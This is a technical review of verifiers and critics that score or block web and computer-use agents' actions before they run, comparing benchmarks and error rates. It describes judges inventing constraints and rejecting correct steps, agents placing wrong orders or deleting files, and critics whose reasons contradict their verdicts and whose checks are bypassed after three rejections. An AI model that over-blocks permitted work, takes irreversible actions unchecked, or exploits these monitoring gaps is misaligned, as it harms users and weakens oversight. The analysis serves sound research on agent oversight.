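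The verifier generates the checklist from only the instruction and the starting address, so the checklist sometimes includes subgoals that are impossible on the site, such as using a filter that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues list this among the three most frequent sources of error. The other two are misinterpreting the current state and mispredicting an action's effect, as when the verifier gives a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the right item.

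### Training pairs from recorded pages

To train the verifier, the team needed examples of good and bad actions on the same page. Human annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites and carried them out in a browser while a program recorded each page and action, which produced 851 usable tasks. The annotator's action on each page became the preferred one. Several language models then proposed alternatives for that page, and the team kept up to five that differed from the annotator's choice. Hand-written rules removed alternatives that were probably just as good, such as typing straight into a search box instead of clicking on it first.

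Nobody executed the rejected actions, so the procedure needs only one visit to each page, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels require returning to the same state eight times. The dataset contains 9,473 preferred and 30,960 rejected actions. Kim and colleagues describe it as 40,000 preference pairs, but that figure appears to be the total number of actions. Pairing each rejected action with the preferred one on the same page gives about 31,000 pairs.

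A drawback of this method is that the labels don't record what the rejected actions would have done. If the right action is to open the order history, clicking "About us" and clicking "Delete account" are both labeled simply as wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also cannot guarantee that every rejected action is bad.

### Results from 2025

The same paper introduced WebRewardBench, which tests a verifier on 776 recorded steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one preferred and four rejected actions. On the part taken from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8B version of Web-Shepherd ranked the preferred action first on 95.7% of steps, and at every step in 85.0% of tasks. GPT-4o scored 53.6% and 15.0% with the same checklists. The WebArena part has only 69 steps and, judging by the percentages, about 20 tasks, so 85.0% probably means 17 tasks. On three larger sets of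 recordings from real websites, Web-Shepherd got every step right on 51% to 61% of tasks. This fell to between 39% and 50% when it wrote its own checklists instead of using the benchmark's.

Averaged over the test sets, the 8B model got every step right on 14.8% of tasks when the program used a single written answer, 48.2% when it used the probabilities behind that answer, and 63.7% with five samples. The single written answer probably did worse because a few items with only three possible labels produce many ties.

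WebArena-lite tests whether better rankings lead to more completed tasks. It has 165 tasks on resettable copies of a shop, a content management system, a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a map. At each step, the policy generated 20 outputs, and the system executed the highest-scoring of the five most frequent actions.

| Verifier | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
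| GPT-4o-mini without a checklist | 15.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% | 39.4% |

The detailed results in the Web-Shepherd paper show a gain of 10.9 percentage points over using no verifier, but the abstract describes this as the gain over using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The gain over GPT-4o-mini is 10.3 points if GPT-4o-mini has a checklist and 18.8 if it doesn't. The abstract also says that Web-Shepherd costs a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini. That comparison is for the 3B version, which costs $4.67 per 1,000 evaluations against $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini. The largest gain came from a different version.

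A poor verifier can be worse than none. When GPT-4o-mini was both the policy and the verifier, without a checklist, its success rate fell by almost eight points. Even with a checklist, using it as the verifier made GPT-4o worse. Web-Shepherd also did harm on one site, GitLab, where the 8B version lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56% to 47%, although there are only about 32 GitLab tasks.

Kim and colleagues also tried a form of resampling. If a candidate action scored lower than the previous step, the policy received the verifier's feedback and revised the action, up to twice. This raised GPT-4o-mini from 23.6% to 27.9%, a much smaller gain than it got from choosing among five candidates. These policies are far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the verifiers' relative quality than of how much a current agent would gain.

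### WebArbiter's objection to checklists

Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue in *WebArbiter* (ICLR 2026) that checklists are brittle. A checklist describes a typical route to the goal, so it can mislead the verifier when a site's layout or wording changes or when several routes work. In one of their GitLab examples, the agent has to create a milestone. The "Issues" menu leads there directly, but Web-Shepherd gives a higher score to opening "Project information", a more conventional first step that only adds a detour.

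In another example, the agent has to answer a comment on a particular merge request (a proposed code change), but its link is broken and the page lists several merge requests. Web-Shepherd favours opening any of them, which looks like progress on an item such as "open the merge request". WebArbiter favours searching for the right one first. This example is more worrying for an agent that can write, because if it skips the search it could post its reply in the wrong discussion.

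WebArbiter compares two candidate actions at a time and writes its judgment in four parts:

1. It summarises the current state of the page and the task.
2. It chooses criteria for this particular decision and gives each a weight.
3. It compares the two actions by these criteria.
4. It names the better action.

With five candidates, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round of a knockout tournament.

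WebArbiter was trained on Web-Shepherd's preference pairs. It first learned to imitate justifications that OpenAI's o3 model wrote for 10,000 of the pairs, each ending in the preferred action. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the roughly 20,000 remaining pairs, with a reward of +1 when its final verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. The reward didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a persuasive justification is not evidence that the verdict followed from it.

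Zhang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four web environments. A verifier gets a step right only if it prefers the correct action to each of four wrong ones. The 7B version of WebArbiter averaged 74.6%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for the 8B version of Web-Shepherd. The explicit criteria seem to help mainly on unfamiliar sites. When o3's justifications left them out, the average fell to 55.2%, but accuracy on Mind2Web, the benchmark closest to the training data, rose from 89.5% to 94.3%.

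Web-Shepherd scored only 43.9% on the WebArena part of the new benchmark, compared with 95.7% on the WebArena part of its own. The new benchmark draws its wrong actions from a wider range of models, including stronger ones, which may make those actions harder to reject. A web verifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on which wrong actions the testers chose.

On WebArena-lite, WebArbiter reached 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the policy and 47.0% with GPT-4o, against 34.3% and 40.7% for Web-Shepherd. These figures are averages over the five sites, so they differ slightly from the overall rates in the table above. The larger gap is 6.4 points, although Zhang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 7.2. The comparison is a little uneven, because the Web-Shepherd figures come from the earlier paper and WebArbiter's percentages imply 155 tasks instead of 165. But even if WebArbiter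 had failed all ten missing tasks, it would have completed 38.2% of tasks overall with GPT-4o-mini, still more than Web-Shepherd's 34.5%.

### Training on live websites without trying every action

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter choose actions while the agent is working. *PRO-CUA* instead uses a PRM to train the policy, which then works without a verifier. Each of its ten training rounds has two stages. In the first, the current policy attempts 256 tasks of up to 20 steps each on live websites, and a program saves the page and history at every step. The sampling is fairly random so that the policy explores.

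In the second stage, the policy proposes a group of new actions for each saved page, without running any of them in the browser. The PRM receives the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot marked where the proposed click would land, and gives each action a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four candidates passes, the average is 0.25, so that candidate gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, before any rescaling. The policy then becomes more likely to propose the successful action. If all four pass, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that page.

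The usual alternative to a PRM is a rule that rewards a candidate action for matching the one in a successful run. This rule needs a successful run, and it can penalize a different action that would have worked just as well. A PRM can also score pages from runs that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives success rates on three live-website benchmarks for policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged whether each run succeeded.

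| Training | WebVoyager (4B / 8B) | Mind2Web-Live (4B / 8B) | Online-Mind2Web (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% / 25.6% | 18.1% / 20.8% | 16.7% / 12.2% |
| Imitating successful runs | 29.7% / 31.8% | 26.4% / 23.6% | 23.7% / 26.9% |
| Rule-based step rewards | 34.7% / 33.8% | 27.8% / 25.0% | 29.9% / 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% / 43.2% | 34.7% / 30.6% | 28.8% / 28.2% |

PRO-CUA gained most on WebVoyager, whose tasks are closest to the training tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the 4B policy did slightly better with rule-based rewards. The extra training pages probably explain much of PRO-CUA's advantage. In a separate WebVoyager experiment that used only pages from successful runs, a small PRM raised the 4B policy to 36.6%, less than two points above the result with rule-based rewards.

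That experiment also compared a lenient PRM, which approved over 70% of actions, with a stricter one that approved about half. The resulting policies performed almost equally well (36.6% and 36.8%), because subtracting the group average removes much of the effect of leniency. A blocking threshold at run time would not correct for leniency in this way. *PRO-CUA* argues more generally that training tolerates a noisy PRM because errors average out over many updates, whereas at run time a single wrong preference determines what the agent does.

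This argument is convincing for random errors, but not for systematic ones. If a PRM always gives a high score to submitting a form without checking it, every update makes the policy more likely to do that. The method also doesn't remove all risk from training. Although the candidate actions in the second stage never run, the first stage executes one real action per step, so a policy exploring a checkout page could buy something.

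### Progress and harm on the same button

Suppose the agent ordering the ink cartridge has reached the page with the "Place order" button. It can either place the order or open the basket to check what is in it, which is a read-only probe. The first three checklist items appear complete, so both actions get the same scores on them, say 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. On the last item, placing the order gets 0.95 and opening the basket gets 0.10. The averages are 0.94 and 0.73, so Web-Shepherd ranks placing the order higher and the agent places it.

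This click does the most to advance the user's goal if the basket contains the black cartridge, but does the most damage of any click on the page if it contains the colour cartridge. Unless the verifier notices the mistake, it gives the click the same score in both cases. The score is also the same whether the shop offers free returns or accepts none.

An estimate of harm needs to include the cost of a mistake. Suppose 5% of such orders are wrong, a wrong order costs the user $40, and checking the basket costs 10 cents of computing and catches 80% of the mistakes. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 = $1.60 on average, far more than it costs. If 5% of search queries were wrong and each wrong one cost 50 cents, the same check would save only 2 cents, less than it costs. A progress score might reflect the 5%, but it doesn't include the $40. It is also a poor estimate of the 5%, since 0.94 is an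 average over four subgoals, not the probability that the order is correct.

A threshold would not fix this. Any threshold low enough to allow the scroll on the search page, at 0.13, also allows the order, at 0.94, and raising it blocks harmless exploration before it blocks the order. Adding "confirm the contents of the basket" to the checklist helps only a little. If the new item gets 0 when the agent orders immediately and 0.95 when it checks first, the averages become 0.75 and 0.77, so checking scores only slightly higher. If the verifier gives the missing check even 0.15 for partial progress, ordering immediately scores higher again, at 0.78. An average lets progress on other items make up for a skipped check, but the check should be a condition for placing the order.

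WebArbiter chooses its own criteria, so in principle it can consider harm, but one of its reported failures shows why that is not enough. The agent had to check a user's to-do list on GitLab, and the candidate actions were clicking the "To-Do List" entry and hovering over it. WebArbiter gave "Correctness & safety" a weight of 40% and chose hovering, because clicking might cause unnecessary navigation. Hovering did nothing on that page. Zhang and colleagues rightly count this as an error, since opening a to-do list is harmless, but much the same reasoning would have been sensible for a "Place order" button. The verifier has to distinguish clicks that are hard to undo from those that aren't, and the accessibility tree often doesn't show what a click will do.

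The training labels also discourage caution where it is needed. In a recorded purchase, the preferred action on the final page is normally the click that places the order, so a verifier that favoured checking the basket first would earn −1. WebPRMBench takes its correct actions from the successful runs with the fewest steps, after reviewers removed detours. An extra look at the basket counts as a detour, so a more careful verifier could score lower.

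In another failure, the explanation for a candidate action said it would click "Set status", but the ID in the command was wrong. WebArbiter accepted the action because the explanation matched the task. At a checkout, the same kind of error could lead it to approve an action described as "review the basket" whose ID belongs to the order button. PRO-CUA's mark on the screenshot should make this mistake easier to catch. But under its grading instructions, the PRM judges only whether the action hits the right target, fits what is on the screen, avoids repetition and advances the task. The PRM must predict what the action will do, but the instructions don't mention whether anyone could undo it. It must also reject any action that wastes a step, so an unnecessary look at the basket would probably score 0 and placing the order would score 1.

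Success rates on these benchmarks don't show the difference, because an agent that orders the wrong cartridge and one that gives up before paying both count as failures. Kim and colleagues warn that web agents could submit unauthorised forms or change user data, and recommend permission controls and human oversight. Human-labelled tests such as AgentProcessBench can measure how accurately a model judges single steps, but the harm a wrong step would do has to be estimated separately. That estimate matters more when a system uses progress scores to explore a site, as tree-search agents such as WebOperator do, because exploring means executing actions that may be wrong.

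## AgentProcessBench: how accurately models judge single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models judge individual steps by tool-using agents. A system that blocks actions needs to judge a single action, often with nothing to compare it to. WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench instead test whether a verifier prefers a right action to several wrong ones.

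AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps, and people labelled every step. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, produced the trajectories by each attempting the same 200 tasks. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, with 50 from each. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA research questions require web searches and files. BFCL tests sequences of function calls, and in τ²-Bench the agent serves customers under a written company policy.

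### Helpful, neutral and harmful steps

Each step gets one of three labels:

- **+1 (helpful):** the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool or by correcting an earlier mistake.
- **0 (neutral):** the step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1 (harmful):** the step is wrong or counterproductive. Misreading a tool's output, breaking the company's policy and repeating a failed action unchanged all count.

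The neutral label is there because agents often have to try things to learn how an environment works. With only two labels, a sensible search that finds nothing would have to count as either progress or a mistake.

If a step is harmful, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect.

Two trained annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.767. The annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. They don't seem to have just copied the suggestions, since the final labels matched the three models' labels only 67% to 72% of the time. But seeing the same suggestions may have raised the annotators' agreement.

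In one τ²-Bench trajectory, a customer with a delayed flight says she is a Gold member and demands the maximum compensation. The table shows how the annotators and two models labelled the agent's eight steps.

| Agent's step | People | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greets the customer | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Asks for her user ID, reservation and flight date | +1 | +1 | +1 |
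| 3. Checks the flight's status | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Offers her $50 as a Gold member | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Looks up her account, which lists her as a regular member | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6. Points out the mismatch and repeats that the policy allows $50 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7. Transfers the case to a human colleague | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8. Asks the customer to hold | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Step 4 is harmful because the agent accepted the customer's claim without checking it. The agent makes that check in step 5, so the error stops carrying over. Step 5 would also have received −1 if the agent had issued the $50 certificate instead, and probably 0 if the account lookup had timed out.

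GPT-5.2 rejected step 6 because the agent hadn't confirmed that the customer qualified for $50. Fan and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, but its objection seems at least defensible. Some of the measured errors are probably disagreements of this kind.

### Two measures of a judge

*Step accuracy* is the share of all steps on which the model's label matches the human one. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the model puts the first −1 on the same step as the annotators. A trajectory also counts as correct if neither the model nor the annotators found any harmful step.

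The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In the example, Gemini missed the only error but still has a step accuracy of 7/8, or 87.5%, while GPT-5.2 found the error and has a step accuracy of 62.5%. On first-error accuracy, the trajectory counts as correct for GPT-5.2 and incorrect for Gemini.

First-error accuracy also corrects for differences in how long agents continue after a mistake, because it counts every trajectory once, while step accuracy gives more weight to agents that keep going. These differences also affect the share of steps that are helpful. Suppose two agents each take two helpful steps and then a harmful one. If one gives up there, 67% of its steps are helpful. If the other takes seven more steps that build on the mistake, only 20% are. Similarly, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of helpful steps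 because it tended to quit difficult tasks early. A high share of helpful steps is therefore poor evidence that an agent is good.

### Results for 20 models

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, counting versions with and without extended reasoning ("thinking") separately.

| Model | Step accuracy: standard / thinking | First-error accuracy: standard / thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% / 81.6% | 55.0% / 65.8% |
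| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% / 75.9% | 56.8% / 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% / – | 61.1% / – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% / 72.8% | 55.2% / 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% / 71.0% | 58.3% / 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0% / 68.5% | 43.9% / 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% / 63.2% | 40.7% / 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% / 60.0% | 44.4% / 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% / 58.8% | 38.9% / 44.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% / – | 42.1% / – |
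| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% / – | 40.2% / – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% / – | 37.5% / – |

Even the best judge misplaced the first error, or was wrong about whether there was one, in more than a third of trajectories. Thinking usually helped, although it slightly lowered GPT-5.2's first-error accuracy.

The step accuracies are less impressive when compared with a judge that labels every step helpful. Going by the published shares of helpful steps, that judge would score roughly 63%, better than eight of the 11 open models in the lower half of the table. On BFCL, where most steps are helpful, it would score about 77%, which only three of the 20 models reached. GAIA separates the models better because about half of its steps are harmful. The thinking version of Gemini scored 79.7% there, while the standard Qwen3-4B scored 35.8%, slightly below what labeling every step helpful would score.

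Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) applied the same labelling scheme to 200 trajectories of coding agents working with video and audio. GPT-5.5 matched 74.6% of the human labels, GPT-5.4 matched 73.7% on about a third of the budget, and GPT-5.4-mini matched 58.8%. These numbers can't be compared directly with the table above because the trajectories are different.

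In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the step with the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 45.2% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated tests, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Some of the misses may have occurred because the set-up cut each step off after 1,500 characters, or because it was unclear which mistake was decisive.

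Training can improve small judges, but it has helped much less with agents than with mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correctly predicting whether a whole attempt succeeded. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark, but its first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Their analysis suggests that outcome training works better in mathematics because the validity of a proof's steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, so a model that learns to predict the outcome has to learn about the steps. In agent tasks, the link between steps and outcome can be much weaker.

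### False passes and blocked reads

Fan and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and found that both gave too many steps a +1, especially Qwen. In a resampling loop, every harmful action labelled +1 would be a false pass. Judges typically overlooked small factual errors in long texts, subtle misuse of tools, and agents repeating a failed action unchanged.

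Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Fan and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of telling them from harmful ones, but when the two models mislabelled a neutral step, they often labelled it +1. This error does no harm in a loop that blocks only steps labelled −1, since the action would pass either way. It matters more in a loop that executes the highest-scoring candidate, where an unnecessary search could tie with a useful one.

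Labelling a neutral or helpful step as harmful is a worse error. In the benchmark's error analysis, some judges invented constraints and rejected correct steps, and some couldn't tell reasonable exploration from wasteful repetition. Much of an agent's exploration is read-only probes, and blocking them can make a later write more dangerous.

Suppose before step 4 of the customer-service example, the policy proposes looking up the account 80% of the time and offering compensation immediately 20% of the time. A verifier passes 70% of the offers, because they look like progress, but only 50% of the lookups. If the system resamples until something passes, the agent makes the premature offer with probability 0.14/(0.14 + 0.40), or 26%, compared with 20% without a verifier. If the verifier passed 90% of the lookups and still 70% of the offers, the probability would be 16%. Resampling until something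 passes helps only if the verifier is more likely to pass a right action than a wrong one *at that step*, and a good average over thousands of steps doesn't guarantee this.

The carry-over rule could also make a false alarm lead to further rejections. A verifier that follows the rule will reject actions that build on an earlier mistake until the agent corrects it. This is sensible if the mistake is real, but after a false alarm the agent has nothing to correct. GPT-5.2 objected to step 6 and then made two more rejections, so in a live loop it could have stopped the agent from handing the case to a person.

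Judges may also notice real errors late. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gave models finished trajectories with an inserted error and asked which step contained it. GPT-4.1 was right 58.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 57.2%. Most of their wrong answers named a later step, typically eight steps after the error. A live verifier with the same delay would let eight more actions run before flagging the error.

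### Choosing the best of eight attempts

Step labels can also help choose among finished attempts. On GAIA, Fan and colleagues had five models select one of eight attempts at each question. The models chose by the outcome they predicted, by the share of steps they labelled helpful, or by filtering on predicted outcome first and then using the step labels.

| Judge | Predicted outcome | Share of helpful steps | Two stages |
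|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the predicted outcome improved the result for every judge, but the percentages imply a test of only 53 questions, so the gains for Gemini and the standard DeepSeek model are one question each. Taking the most common answer, with no judge, gave 49.1%, which matched or beat the two-stage method for two of the five judges. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

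For all five judges, selecting attempts by the number of helpful steps did worse than selecting them by the proportion of steps that were helpful, perhaps because a count favours long attempts.

### Finished trajectories and proposed actions

The judges in AgentProcessBench read the complete trajectory before labelling any of it. They are instructed to judge each step only by what the agent knew at the time, but they can still see the later messages. In the customer-service example, the judge can read the account record that contradicts the customer's claim. A verifier judging the $50 offer before the agent made it would have had to notice that nobody had checked the claim.

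Accuracy on proposed actions is therefore probably lower than these results suggest, at least where the effect of an action is hard to predict. It could occasionally be higher, since a shorter history gives the model less to be confused by. The labels may also reflect some hindsight. Fan and colleagues note that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what a search found.

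*DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's labels to test a verifier without access to the rest of the trajectory. This "progress meter" takes the history so far and estimates how much text the agent still has to generate to complete the task. If the estimate falls after an action, the action counts as progress. On held-out trajectories, with neutral steps excluded, the meter distinguished helpful from harmful steps 56.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for direct prompting, which is barely better than guessing. The other meters in the paper are built on a 4-billion-parameter model, so a larger one might do better. But the meter needs each action's result, because it compares the history before and after the action. Remaining text is also an imperfect measure of progress, since an agent that wrongly skips an account lookup has less left to write.

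*ToolPRMBench* (2026) is closer to the decision a verifier makes at run time. It gives the judge the history and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Larger and generally more capable models did better. However, the judge always has a correct action to compare with, while a live verifier may be given only wrong candidates. OS-Critic Bench tests how well judges assess single proposed actions in computer use.

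## OS-Oracle and other critics that judge a click before it happens

An agent that operates a computer through its screen reads a screenshot and proposes an action, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates, a keystroke or some text to type. Before the system executes that action, a critic for computer use receives the user's goal, a record of earlier actions, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It returns a verdict, usually with a written reason and sometimes with a suggestion for a better action. The critic has to judge the action without a screenshot of its result, which would settle most doubts.

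### GUI-Critic-R1

*Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GUI-Critic-R1 as the first critic to check actions on a graphical interface before they run. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to rename an audio recording and the agent proposes clicking the delete button, but the critic flags the click as a mistake before it happens.

GUI-Critic-R1 has 7 billion parameters. It describes the screen, predicts what the action will do, explains whether that helps, and answers "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the answer is "Incorrect", it also suggests a better action. The agent reads the criticism and suggestion, then decides again.

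Wrong actions for training are scarce because public recordings of phone use mostly show correct ones. Wanyan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to propose actions on recorded screens. They kept the proposals that a rule marked as wrong and dropped any example whose label conflicted with GPT-4o's output. The critic's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 50.5% when they trained it on randomly substituted actions instead of the model's own mistakes.

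The critic learned from these examples first through supervised fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning. The verdict determined 80% of the reward, the suggestion 10% and the answer's format 10%. The suggestion matched the recorded action in only 52% of cases on familiar apps and 39% on web pages. Some mismatches may have been valid alternatives, but an agent that follows every suggestion will often follow a bad one.

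GUI-Critic-R1's accuracy of 69.2% was for new instructions in the kinds of phone app used in training, where GPT-4o scored 66.0%. GPT-4o did better on unfamiliar apps (62.3% against 58.8%) and on web pages (68.5% against 63.1%). On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, GUI-Critic-R1 raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, or from 26 tasks to 32. GPT-4o didn't help when it judged actions beforehand, but it raised the rate to 25.0% when it judged them afterwards, with the resulting screenshot. Wanyan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting what an action will do. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends comparing real screenshots from before and after an action for a similar reason. This is a sensible way to catch a mistake the agent can undo, such as opening the wrong menu, but it can't prevent the agent from deleting a file.

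### How OS-Oracle builds wrong actions

*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), later published at the CVPR 2026 conference, extended the idea to phones, websites and desktop computers. Its critic also has 7 billion parameters, and it answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an action helps complete the task. It judges one action at a time, whereas a critic that compares two actions, as WebArbiter does, has to prefer one even if both are useless.

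A program creates the wrong actions from recorded trajectories by imitating four typical failures:

| Failure | How the program imitates it |
|---|---|
| Missing a small change on the screen | It types before clicking on the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or adds a useless scroll |
| Not recovering from a wrong turn | It swaps in the next screen from a similar-looking recording, and labels every action except "back" as wrong |
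| Stopping at the wrong time | It adds actions to a finished task, or cuts a task short and declares it complete |
| Clicking the wrong element | It moves the click to another element on the same screen |

The labels are easy to produce because a program creates each mistake, so nobody has to find it in a failed run. Seven public datasets yielded about 163,000 right actions and 151,000 wrong ones. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each label, and for wrong actions it was given the type of error.

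Researchers disagree about whether such artificial mistakes are good enough for training critics. *GAIA* (2026), which is unrelated to the GAIA research questions, argues that errors generated by simple rules don't resemble those of real agents. Wu and colleagues tested their method by training two critics on the same 50,000 right actions. The critic also trained on 50,000 artificial mistakes reached 60.0% accuracy, while the one also trained on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had identified as wrong reached 55.4%, below the untrained model's 58.3%. The lower score probably reflects GPT-4o's unreliable labels more than real mistakes in general. The random substitutions that failed for GUI-Critic-R1 were also much cruder than the four imitations in the table. Neither team ran the more informative test, which would compare carefully imitated mistakes with a real agent's mistakes labelled by people.

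Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the critic to write a reason and then a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the right verdict (90% of the reward), the right format (5%) and a reason that agrees with the verdict (5%). Wu and colleagues added the reward for agreement because ordinary reinforcement learning produced reasons that contradicted the verdicts. In one case, an agent that had to record some audio tapped "Get started" on the app's welcome screen. The critic wrote that this was a mistake and that the agent should go back, but then approved the tap.

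A program checks whether the critic's reason agrees with its verdict by counting approving words such as "valid" and disapproving words such as "incorrect" in the reason. If the counts are equal, another language model decides. The extra reward for agreement raised it from 90.5% to 99.6%, which makes the explanations easier to follow, but the verdicts didn't become more reliable, as accuracy went from 66.1% to 65.3%.

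### Similar accuracy, different errors

OS-Critic Bench contains 738 proposed actions: 438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on websites. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated the actions, and human experts judged whether each one advanced the task. An action could count as correct even if it differed from the recorded one. About half of the actions are correct, so a critic that approves everything would score about 50%.

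OS-Oracle scored 68.0%, almost the same as GPT-5 at 68.2%. It was the best model on phones, at 70.8%, and most of its training data comes from phones. On desktops it scored 65.8%, well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.3%.

The overall figures hide a large difference in the kinds of error. Wu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines how many right actions a critic approves with how many of its approvals are right. If exactly half of the actions are right, these two numbers determine both error rates. With accuracy A,

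share of right actions approved = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

For OS-Oracle, this is 0.728 × 0.320 / 0.272, or about 86%, which means that it blocks 14% of right actions. Since accuracy is the average of the share of right actions approved and the share of wrong actions stopped, it must stop about 50% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for other critics gives:

| Critic | Accuracy | False blocks (share of right actions) | False passes (share of wrong actions) |
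|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 33% | 31% |
| OS-Oracle | 68.0% | 14% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 22% | 54% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 11% | 70% |

These are estimates, because the split between right and wrong actions is probably not exactly even. But GPT-5 clearly stops more mistakes than OS-Oracle, and it also interrupts correct actions far more often.

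A yes-or-no verdict also does not distinguish an inefficient action from a wrong one. *Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) graded about 31 possible actions on each page as optimal, valid but inefficient, plausible but wrong, or unrelated. Given one inefficient action and one plausible mistake, GPT-5 scored the inefficient one higher 59.8% of the time and GPT-4o 48.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic with this weakness will block harmless but inefficient actions along with wrong ones.

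Like Web-Shepherd's scores, their grades measure progress but not risk. For the instruction to buy a black sweater, they grade "Buy Now" as optimal and "Add to Cart" as only valid, even though adding the sweater to the cart leaves time to check the order.

### Three attempts, and then the click

In the online tests, the agent resamples whenever the critic answers "No", up to three times. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The models are UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent trained for computer use, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model.

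| Agent and benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

OS-Oracle helped in all four cases, but for UI-TARS the gain on AndroidWorld was about two tasks. The supplement to *OS-Oracle* attributes this to UI-TARS following feedback poorly. Another likely reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed 95% of the OSWorld tasks on its own, so bad advice could turn very few successes into failures.

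Current agents succeed much more often, so mistaken rejections can do them more harm. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 on a revised version of the benchmark. Suppose an agent's actions are right 90% of the time and OS-Oracle makes errors at the rates estimated above. It would wrongly reject about 13% of all actions and correctly reject about 5%, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be false alarms.

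If the critic rejects the agent's third attempt, the system executes an action anyway. *OS-Oracle* says in its supplement that the agent regenerates its action for up to three attempts "before execution proceeds", and describes no step at which the system stops or asks a person. Acting anyway is reasonable on a benchmark, where a researcher can reset the emulator and refusing to act would usually fail the task. On a real account, it removes the critic's protection when it is most needed, at the hard steps where all of the agent's proposals are wrong.

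### HiViG: a record of the past and a mark on the screen

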